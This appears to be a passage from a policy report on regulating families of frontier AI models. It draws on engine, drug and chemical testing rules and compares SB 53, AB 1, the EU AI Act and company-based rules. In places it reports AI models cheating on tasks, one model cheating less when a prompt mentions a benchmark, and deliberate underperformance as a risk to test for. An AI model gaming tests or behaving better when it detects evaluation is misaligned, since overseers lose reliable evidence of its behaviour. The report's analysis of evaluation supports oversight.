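So the reply works for harms that require a skill the weaker model lacks. For harms that any model in the family could cause, the relevant facts are how often each model causes them and how many people use it.

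### Dividing up the assessment

A full assessment has many separable parts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has sections on threat modelling, dangerous capabilities, outside testing, safeguards, monitoring after launch and deliberate underperformance. A developer could reuse some of these for a smaller model in the same family but would have to redo others. The EU's Code of Practice already requires the developer to consider known differences in propensities and safeguards before it can skip a model's full assessment.

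| Part of the assessment | Does the top model's result carry over? | What each other member needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling: how a harm could come about | Mostly, if people get access in the same way | A new look if the weights are open or the model has new tools |
| Dangerous capability, when the top model falls short of the danger line | Yes, for members that score lower on that kind of task | A quick test to confirm that they do |
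| Dangerous capability, when the top model crosses the line | No | Its own result |
| Cheating and other propensities | No | Its own test, in conditions close to real use |
| Refusals trained into the model | No | Its own test, repeated for compressed versions |
| Classifiers, monitoring and account bans | Mostly, if the same systems cover both models | A check that they work with this model, and other protections if people can download it |
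| Reach | No | An estimate of users, uses and access |

xAI seems to have followed something like this division when it released a faster version of Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives separate results for abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, which are skills with both harmless and harmful uses. The company could have pointed readers to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which it had issued only a month before.

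In the example family, the developer would test Medium's refusals and its tendency to cheat. Each test might take a few hundred automated runs. Code needs both tests and its own hacking evaluation. Anyone can remove Small's refusals, so the developer should instead test dangerous capabilities on a copy it has fine-tuned to comply.

Results about safeguards also need a date, because a model's behavior can change after release. SecureBio regularly runs 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, on models already on the market. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November 2026. One Anthropic model, however, went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. The change probably helped biologists, but a report based on launch-day tests would no longer have described the model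 they were using.

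## How other industries choose which product to test

Regulators of engines, medicines and chemicals have long let test results for one product stand for others. McKernon and colleagues took their idea of a model family from this practice, particularly from how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles medicines sold in several strengths. But the older rules also require evidence that the grouped products are alike, which the registry proposal does not.

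### Engine families

The clearest rules cover diesel engines for off-road machines such as tractors and excavators. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each engine family it sells. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, set out how to group engines into a family and which engine to test.

Engines in one family generally have to match on ten points, including the fuel, cooling system, combustion chamber, exhaust treatment, power category, cylinder width and the distance each piston travels. Most of these points affect how the fuel burns or what happens to the exhaust, so engines that match should pollute in similar ways. A family lasts for one model year.

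The manufacturer can depart from the list only with evidence. It may split a group of matching engines if it shows that their emissions will differ. In unusual circumstances, it may combine engines that don't match if it shows that their emissions will be similar. A family that combines two power categories must meet the stricter category's standards. Under the registry proposal, by contrast, developers could merge or split model families largely as they choose.

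By default, the manufacturer tests the version in each family that injects the most fuel into each cylinder per combustion cycle at maximum torque. If good engineering judgment suggests that another version is more likely to exceed a limit, or would come closer to one, the manufacturer must test that version instead. Its application must explain the choice. An AI regulator could similarly make the model with the most training compute the default, and require the developer of the example family to test Code instead because of Code's security training.

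The manufacturer then adds an allowance for wear. Suppose the limit for a pollutant is 0.40 grams per kilowatt-hour, a new engine emits 0.33, and tests over many hours of running suggest this will rise by 0.05 over the engine's useful life. The engine counts as emitting 0.38 and passes. If any test engine is over the limit for any pollutant, the whole family fails.

The EPA can require tests of a second engine besides the one the manufacturer chose, and under eCFR's *Test engine selection* it can pick any version in the family for its own tests. The EPA's results then become the official ones for that engine. Before testing, the EPA may set the engine's adjustable parts to any position they can physically reach, so a manufacturer can't pass by supplying an engine on its cleanest setting.

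A manufacturer that wants to add a version to a certified family must first tell the EPA. It has to show that the original test engine is still a suitable choice or supply new test data. It can start production without waiting for a decision, but by doing so it agrees to recall at its own expense any engines the EPA finds don't comply.

The worst-case product depends on the type of pollution. For small engines, eCFR's *What testing requirements apply for certification?* directs manufacturers to test the version most likely to exceed the combined limit on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. Fuel vapour can seep through the walls of the tank, so FindLaw's *How do I select engine families?* (a copy of the rules for recreational vehicles) gives the example of testing the tank with the thinnest walls. That tank may not be on the vehicle with the dirtiest engine.

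Even a well-chosen test engine can have lower emissions of some pollutants than other engines in its family. Suppose engine A emits 90% of the limit for nitrogen oxides and 60% of the limit for soot, while engine B emits 70% and 95%. The manufacturer tests B because it comes closest to a limit. But B emits less nitrogen oxides than A, so its result doesn't show that A complies with that limit. The rules tell manufacturers to consider every pollutant when they choose, and the EPA's power to demand a second engine is useful in cases like this.

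### Medicines in several strengths

Until October 1990, a company that wanted to sell a generic drug (a copy of an existing medicine) had to file a separate application for every strength and every colour. The FDA's non-binding guide *Variations in Drug Products that May Be Included in a Single ANDA* (1998) recommends one application for several strengths if they have the same ingredients, dosage form, medical uses and route into the body.

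McKernon and colleagues cite this as a precedent for registering similar models together. But the FDA's grouping depends heavily on whether test results for one version of a drug also apply to another. A generic drug maker may have to run a study in people to show that the body absorbs its product as it does the original. The FDA can waive that study for a lower strength if the company has done it on a higher one. If the two formulations differ too much for a waiver, the FDA recommends separate applications.

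Sometimes studying only the highest strength of a drug isn't enough. The FDA describes a product with five strengths whose inactive ingredients are all in acceptable proportion. Its reviewers suggest studying both the lowest and the highest, though one application can still cover all five.

A stronger version of a product can also count as a different product. If a skin patch is stronger only because it is bigger, it belongs in the same application as the smaller patches. Patches of the same size that release different amounts of the drug through a membrane need separate applications, because the company manufactures each strength differently. A large AI model and a small one are more like the membrane patches, because the developer trained them separately and on different data.

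Drug companies also have to show how long a medicine keeps, and they can save work by testing only the two ends of a range, which is called bracketing. *Bracketing and Matrixing designs for Stability Testing of Drug Substances* (2002) is the European Medicines Agency (EMA) edition of a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators. Its example is a medicine in three strengths (50, 75 and 100 mg) and three container sizes (15, 100 and 500 ml). With three batches of each combination, a full study would track 27 sets of samples. Bracketing leaves out the middle strength and the middle container size, which cuts this to 12.

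The company can't claim a longer shelf life for the products in the middle than for the less stable of the two extremes. If the 50 mg version lasts 36 months and the 100 mg version lasts 24, the company can claim at most 24 months for the 75 mg version.

Bracketing is appropriate only if the company can show that the products it tests are the extremes. The guideline generally rules it out for strengths with different inactive ingredients. If both the container size and the amount inside vary, companies shouldn't assume that the largest and smallest containers are the extremes. They have to compare properties that could affect how the drug keeps, such as wall thickness, the empty space above the contents and how quickly moisture gets in.

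For generic drugs, the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Quality-Related Controlled Correspondence* (2021) allows bracketing only if the active and inactive ingredients stay in the same proportion at every strength. Under bracketing, the company tests three batches each of the highest and lowest strengths. If it used a different strength in its absorption studies, it also tests three batches of that strength.

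ICH has replaced the 2002 guideline. According to *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the final text was published on 26 November 2026, and regulators can now implement it. EMA's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products* describes the new text as a single guideline that supersedes the earlier series.

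### Predicting one chemical's hazards from another's

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, covers substances that companies make or import at more than one tonne a year. As McKernon and colleagues explain, companies must register these substances and supply safety and toxicology data, which the European Chemicals Agency and national authorities evaluate. Read-across fills a gap in this data by predicting a substance's hazards from test results for a similar one. If the prediction is good, the company avoids a test that may be expensive or involve animals.

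Substances with similar structures can have very different effects. Methanol and ethanol are both simple alcohols, and their molecules differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms. But the body turns methanol, and not ethanol, into formic acid, which can cause blindness. A prediction from structure alone would miss this difference, so a convincing case for read-across has to explain, with supporting data, why the body should respond to two substances in the same way.

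Read-across relies more on similarity than the engine rules do, because the tested substance does not have to be more hazardous than the untested one. The EU's comparison with a safe reference model combines the two approaches by requiring a model to be similar to the reference and to score no higher.

### Why the worst case is easier to find among engines

The rules for engines and medicines start from a particular harm, such as soot or a drug that spoils early. They group products by the properties that determine that harm, and the applicant tests the product most likely to perform badly. The applicant must also justify the grouping, at least where it departs from a standard list.

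The grouping makes the worst case easy to find. An engine that burns more fuel than another may still pollute less if it has a particulate filter and the other doesn't. Among engines with the same combustion chamber and exhaust treatment, though, the amount of fuel burned is a good guide to pollution. Similarly, strength is a reasonable way to rank tablets made from the same mixture.

AI developers can't yet hold the important properties constant like this, because researchers don't know all of them. If a regulator copied the engine rules and grouped models by basic design, number of parameters and original training run, Medium and Code would be in the same group, even though Code scores 30 points higher on the cyberattack test. The regulator could add later training data to the list, but it would then have to decide how much new data, and on which subjects, makes a model different. Nobody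 has measured this well enough to write a rule.

Bracketing by compute would also fail. From least to most training compute, the models in the example family are Small, Medium, Code and Large. If the developer tested only Small and Large, it would get scores of 20% and 60% and might assume that the other two fell within that range, but Code scores 75%. A drug regulator would probably have refused this design from the start, because Code's extra security training is like a new ingredient and the developer couldn't have shown that Small and Large were the extremes.

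A worst-case rule would work better for versions of a model that differ in one well-understood way. If a developer sells the same weights at several levels of reasoning effort, it can test the highest level and quickly check that more reasoning improves the score. Several customer-service versions trained on similar data might also form a reasonable group. These groups are much narrower than most product families, so the savings would be smaller than the registry proposal suggests.

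The other difficulty is that a model carries several risks, and the most capable model isn't the worst case for all of them. In the example family, each risk could call for a different test model:

| Risk | Model to test first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks through the developer's own service | Code | Highest score on the cyberattack test |
| Help with biological weapons through the same service | Large | Highest score on the biology test |
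| Misuse after someone removes the safeguards | Small | The only model that people can download |
| Cheating on tasks | Unknown | Neither size nor capability predicts it reliably |

Engines pose a milder version of this problem, so the regulations use different test products for exhaust and fuel vapour. An AI regulator could likewise choose a test model separately for each risk. Fully testing four models for four risks would take 16 assessments, while testing only the worst-case model for each risk would take four. The developer would still need to run quick tests on every model to find the worst cases, and for cheating it might have to test all four models fully.

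That is a much better use of the comparison than choosing one model to represent a family on everything. ICH takes a similar view of matrixing, another shortcut in drug testing, in which companies test a different selection of samples at each date. EMA's text advises against matrixing across different kinds of test, so a company shouldn't check some samples only for strength and others only for purity. It also rules out matrixing if earlier data vary widely, and cheating rates vary widely even among one company's models.

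### Products that change after the test

The allowance for wear depends on the manufacturer being able to predict how an engine will get worse. A model can become more dangerous after release, but the estimates Heim and Koessler cited for improvements after pretraining vary too widely to serve as an allowance. The estimates also describe general performance, so they are little help in predicting a particular skill such as hacking.

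Choosing the right product or AI model to test doesn't help much if it behaves unusually well during the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The eCFR rules for off-road engines require manufacturers to describe every device that adjusts the emission controls, what triggers it, and how far the official test covers it. An AI developer can't supply a list like that for a model. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark, but nobody wrote software to make it do that, and the developer may not know what else has the same effect.

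The EPA's approach to adjustable parts is easier to copy. If the public can change a setting, the regulator can test the product at its worst setting. For a closed model, that could mean testing it with the fewest safeguards any customer can get, and for Small, testing a copy trained not to refuse requests.

The EPA can also let manufacturers start production before it has decided about a new version, because they have already agreed to a recall. A developer can similarly withdraw Medium or Code from its own service, but it can't withdraw Small, so the evidence about Small has to be ready before release.

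## Who bears the burden, and whether it is fair

Developers pay for the tests and reports these rules require, and officials spend time reading the reports. If the rules don't cover a dangerous model, the public bears the risk.

### How many models, and what each one costs

By June 2025 at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, and only a handful had passed 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and 235 by 2030 (range 61 to 528). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

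The forecast for 10^26 may be too high. Epoch AI based it on outside estimates of compute, and Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than that. But Epoch AI counts only notable models with their own new training run. It counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This groups models by descent, so a law requiring a report on every released version would produce many more reports than these figures indicate.

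A small team could probably handle reading the reports. If an official needs two weeks for each, reviewing 103 to 306 of them once would take roughly 4 to 13 years of one person's work. Testing the models is harder, because it takes technical staff whom governments struggle to hire.

Developers rarely publish what a full assessment costs, but some details are known. OpenAI needed 31 scientists for the human baselines on two biology tests. The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for most outside evaluations. Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen within a week of each other, so testers taking that long would have had to work on both at the same time. Automated runs are much cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's 12 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra on its simulated network cost a median of $168 each, or about $2,000 in total, not counting the staff who built the network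 and checked the results.

Suppose a full assessment costs $1 million. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an early draft of California's law, puts the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run in the high tens of millions of dollars, so the assessment would add between 1% and 2%. Small cost $4.8 million to train at the price used earlier, so the same assessment would add 21%. A uniform duty therefore burdens a small model much more, which is a good reason to look for savings within a family. It is also why start-ups complain about how those savings are shared.

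### The small model with a powerful sibling

A hypothetical start-up releases Solo, an open-weight model that performs exactly like Small on every test. It also has 20 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The start-up used 40 trillion tokens, as Small's developer did, but none of them came from a larger model.

| Rule | Small | Solo |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: own training above 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
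| AB 1, if it keeps SB 53's method of counting: own training above 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act: training and synthetic data above 10^25 | Covered | Not covered, unless the Commission designates it |
| Teacher's training included, with a threshold of 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |

Small's developer could fairly object to the last two rows, because the two models would be equally useful to an attacker but only one carries duties. Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, makes the same complaint about compute thresholds in general: models that can do the same things may fall under different rules. It calls the cost of covering harmless models a "compliance tax" but doesn't estimate it.

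One reply is that Large shows what Small's developer can build. That's true, and it is a reason to watch the developer closely. A company that has Large can later write more training text for Small, or give Small the security training it gave Code. But this doesn't make the copies of Small that people have already downloaded any more dangerous than copies of Solo. The reply therefore supports duties on the company much better than duties on the model.

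Small may have picked up abilities from its teacher, Large, that standard tests miss, and Large's results suggest where to look for them. This justifies a few extra tests on Small. If evaluators find nothing, the case for treating Small differently from Solo is weak.

Another reply is that adding a sibling model to an existing report takes little work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers can meet SB 53's reporting duty with the system cards or model cards they already publish. If Small needed a report, a few pages in Large's card might be enough. The reply fails for more expensive duties, such as securing weights or monitoring users, because those expenses recur for each model.

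Both models have open weights, so if officials want the developer to test Small with its refusals removed, Solo needs the same test. The fairest way to remove the difference in burden may be to ask a little more of the start-up.

### The advantage of having a flagship

The complaint about the EU's relief by comparison is the opposite one, that the start-up pays more. Suppose the European Commission has designated both Small and Solo as models with systemic risk, and a full assessment found that Large, even without safeguards, is too weak to help with a serious biological attack. Small's developer can then use Large as its safe reference model and skip outside evaluation for that risk.

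The start-up can't use Large, because it doesn't have Large's weights or know how the developer trained it. If it has no suitable older model of its own, it must look for outside evaluators and give them free access. It would be paying for tests even though the developer of a model that performs exactly the same is exempt from them.

An established developer would have an advantage even without this relief, because it can spread its fixed costs:

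total cost = fixed cost + number of models × cost per model

Suppose it costs $900,000 to hire specialists, work out how harms might happen and build tests, and another $100,000 to run the tests on each model. The developer of the example family would pay $1.3 million for its four models, or $325,000 each. The start-up would pay $1 million for its one model.

The established developer can answer that it has still paid more in total, that it got no relief for Large, and that its saving on Small is a return on that earlier work. The start-up will get the same return later, since Solo can serve as the reference for its next model once Solo has passed a full assessment. This answer is reasonable if the start-up survives long enough to release a second model. But an extra $300,000 is trivial to a company with billions in revenue, while $1 million could be several months' payroll for a start-up.

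Regulators could reduce the gap without giving up the comparison by publishing good tests, so that each newcomer didn't have to build its own. A developer that published its training data and methods along with its weights could also give other companies enough information to use its model as a reference. A more direct solution would be to let any model skip outside evaluation if it scored below a fixed level on each dangerous-capability test. Small and Solo would then get the same result, whoever made them. But officials would have to choose those levels and keep them current, which the EU's method leaves to developers.

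### Duties for choices that somebody else made

A company that builds on open weights didn't choose the original training data and may not know what it was. If the law treats the company as the new developer, the company has to answer for a model it only partly understands.

California's law mostly avoids this because, on the reading that protects Airbnb, a company can become a frontier developer only through compute it uses itself.

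The EU's one-third test also exempts nearly all such companies, but it can be demanding when the base model is small. Including the compute Large used to generate text for it, Small took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $7 million of compute at the price used earlier. A company that spent this much on further training would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to assess it. If Small's developer kept its compute secret and the company couldn't estimate it, the threshold would fall to about $3.3 million. The complaint would then be entirely justified, because the developer's secrecy would more than halve the further training the company could do before the duties began.

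The complaint is weaker above the one-third mark. A company with $7 million to spend on changing a model can afford some testing, and it knows more than anyone else about what it changed. It also chose to use Small, even though it had no say in Small's training data. It lacks information about the original model, but a rule could require the first developer to supply that.

### Attaching duties to the company

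All three complaints arise because the law sorts models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose instead regulating the large companies that build the most advanced AI. As an illustration, they suggest covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

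Part of their case is that compute has become hard to define. They ask whether a developer should count the compute for synthetic data, or count work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all of its everyday use might count as training. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, a new model with that design might need much less compute, and it is unclear whether the new model should also be covered. Legislators could answer each question, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold.

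Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that no report on a single model would show. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies. It might run hundreds of small models in parallel as one system, which could be more dangerous than a single large model. Or it might have a highly autonomous model with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two might be dangerous only when they work together. Neither model would look alarming in its own report, which is a serious problem for any rule that picks one representative from a family.

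Their proposal would make the family problem legally unimportant. A covered company would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous propensities it had found in the models it was training, storing or offering, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or something else. The developer of the example family would file one report covering all four models, and couldn't avoid describing Code by arguing that it was only a version of Medium.

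The developer would still have to decide which models to test and how thoroughly. If it had never run the cyberattack test on Code, it could truthfully report that it had found no new capability there. Officials could at least notice the omission, because the developer would have to describe its tests. A company-based rule therefore settles who must report and removes the need to define inheritance, but evidence on how to choose a worst-case model for each risk is just as important as before.

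A developer might divide its spending among several companies to keep each one below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, such as the tests of common control in banking law. They add that the manoeuvre would be obvious because only a few companies, between five and ten in the United States by their count, can credibly claim to be at the frontier. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives a similar figure of about five to eight companies for SB 53, and supervising that many is easier than keeping track of 200 models. (The Brookings article is wrong that no current model reaches 10^26 FLOP, since by Epoch AI's estimate xAI's Grok 3 did so in February 2025.)

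The more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They think company-based rules would still be necessary but might not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer for the risk that remains. If Solo turned out to be dangerous, for example, a rule based on spending would miss it while still covering its twin.

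Even Large's developer could fall below the $1 billion figure. At the price used earlier, Large cost $360 million to train. If its developer spent another $500 million on staff, experiments and the other three models, its total would be $860 million. Legislators could choose a lower figure, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, but spending is also hard to define. Accountants would have to decide how much of an engineer's salary counts as research when the engineer also works on products, and developers could game those decisions as easily as a count of FLOP.

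One compromise, suggested by Ball and Ramakrishnan, is to apply company-wide duties to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 already imposes some duties on companies in this way, but it still requires public reports model by model, so Medium, Small and Code don't get one. Requiring a periodic report on all of a frontier developer's models would cover them with little added burden, and regulators wouldn't need to define a model family.

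### Which companies count as large

Rules based on a company's size depend heavily on how legislators measure it. SB 53 first relied on compute alone. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups. A later round of changes, listed in a subsequent analysis by the committee, raised the figure to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

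The revenue test counts a company's revenue from the previous calendar year, together with that of its affiliates. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors, in which case a start-up with a rich backer might count as large. The statute defines affiliates by control, so an ordinary minority stake probably wouldn't make an investor an affiliate.

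AB 1's strongest requirements would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. This spending threshold would cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. It could also exempt a company with a modest AI programme from those requirements, even if the company has large revenue from other businesses.

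The EU AI Act has no company size test for its most advanced category of models, so a start-up whose model passes 10^25 FLOP has the same basic duties as Google. But the Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, and the Code of Practice's safety chapter allows for exempting them from some reporting commitments. Smaller signatories can also ask the AI Office for support with evaluations. The EU usually defines a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. A laboratory with 200 staff and no sales could meet that definition while spending hundreds of millions on training, as long as no larger company controlled it.

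Four hypothetical companies illustrate how much these tests differ in their results. The first, second and fourth have each trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and the third has trained one using 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Company | SB 53 | AB 1 | EU AI Act | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: no revenue, $400 million on research, 200 staff | Lighter duties | Strongest duties | Covered, perhaps with simpler reporting | Not covered |
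| Retailer: $20 billion in revenue, $90 million on research | Strongest duties | Lighter duties | Covered | Not covered |
| Start-up: $30 million in revenue, $60 million on research, 100 staff | Not covered | Lighter duties | Covered, perhaps with simpler reporting | Not covered |
| AI company: $5 billion in revenue, $3 billion on research | Strongest duties | Strongest duties | Covered | Covered |

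The tests give the same result only for the last company. SB 53's result for the laboratory is hard to defend, because a company can build a dangerous model long before it has customers. Revenue is a better sign of what a company can afford, but a law that mainly requires companies to provide information should probably give more weight to research spending, which is a better sign of what they might build next.

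That argument applies to SB 53, which is meant to produce evidence for later policy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A poor choice could also spread beyond California, because New York and Illinois have followed its model and, as Maldonado notes, the bipartisan draft in Congress uses the same compute threshold.

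Mowshowitz disputes the common criticism that rules like these help big companies by burdening their smaller rivals, arguing that AB 1 places meaningful restrictions only on frontier laboratories and would actively disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is right about the state-assigned evaluators, which only the biggest spenders would have to accept. But the bill also lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. If a run of 10^26 costs tens of millions of dollars, a run of 10^25 costs less than $10 million, which many start-ups could afford. Start-ups that did such a run would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. That is a light burden for a company with no incidents, though it would still need somebody on call.

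Fixed thresholds will also cover more companies over time. The law calls for the California Department of Technology to recommend definitions that identify developers "who are themselves at the frontier", and a threshold that more than 200 models have crossed would no longer do that. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would treat Small and Solo alike, but a developer might not learn whether the law applied until it had finished training and testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous capabilities trigger the rules, companies have a reason not to look for them.

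A simpler moving threshold would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Epoch AI's main forecast puts about 11 notable models in that range in 2030, and its alternative scenarios put 3 and 56 there. Start-ups could tell in advance that they were well below the threshold, provided that the leading companies disclosed their compute. The drawback is that models would drop out of the rules as the frontier moved on. This matters more for Small, which would be just as useful to an attacker when the law stopped covering it, than for a closed model, which its developer will eventually retire.
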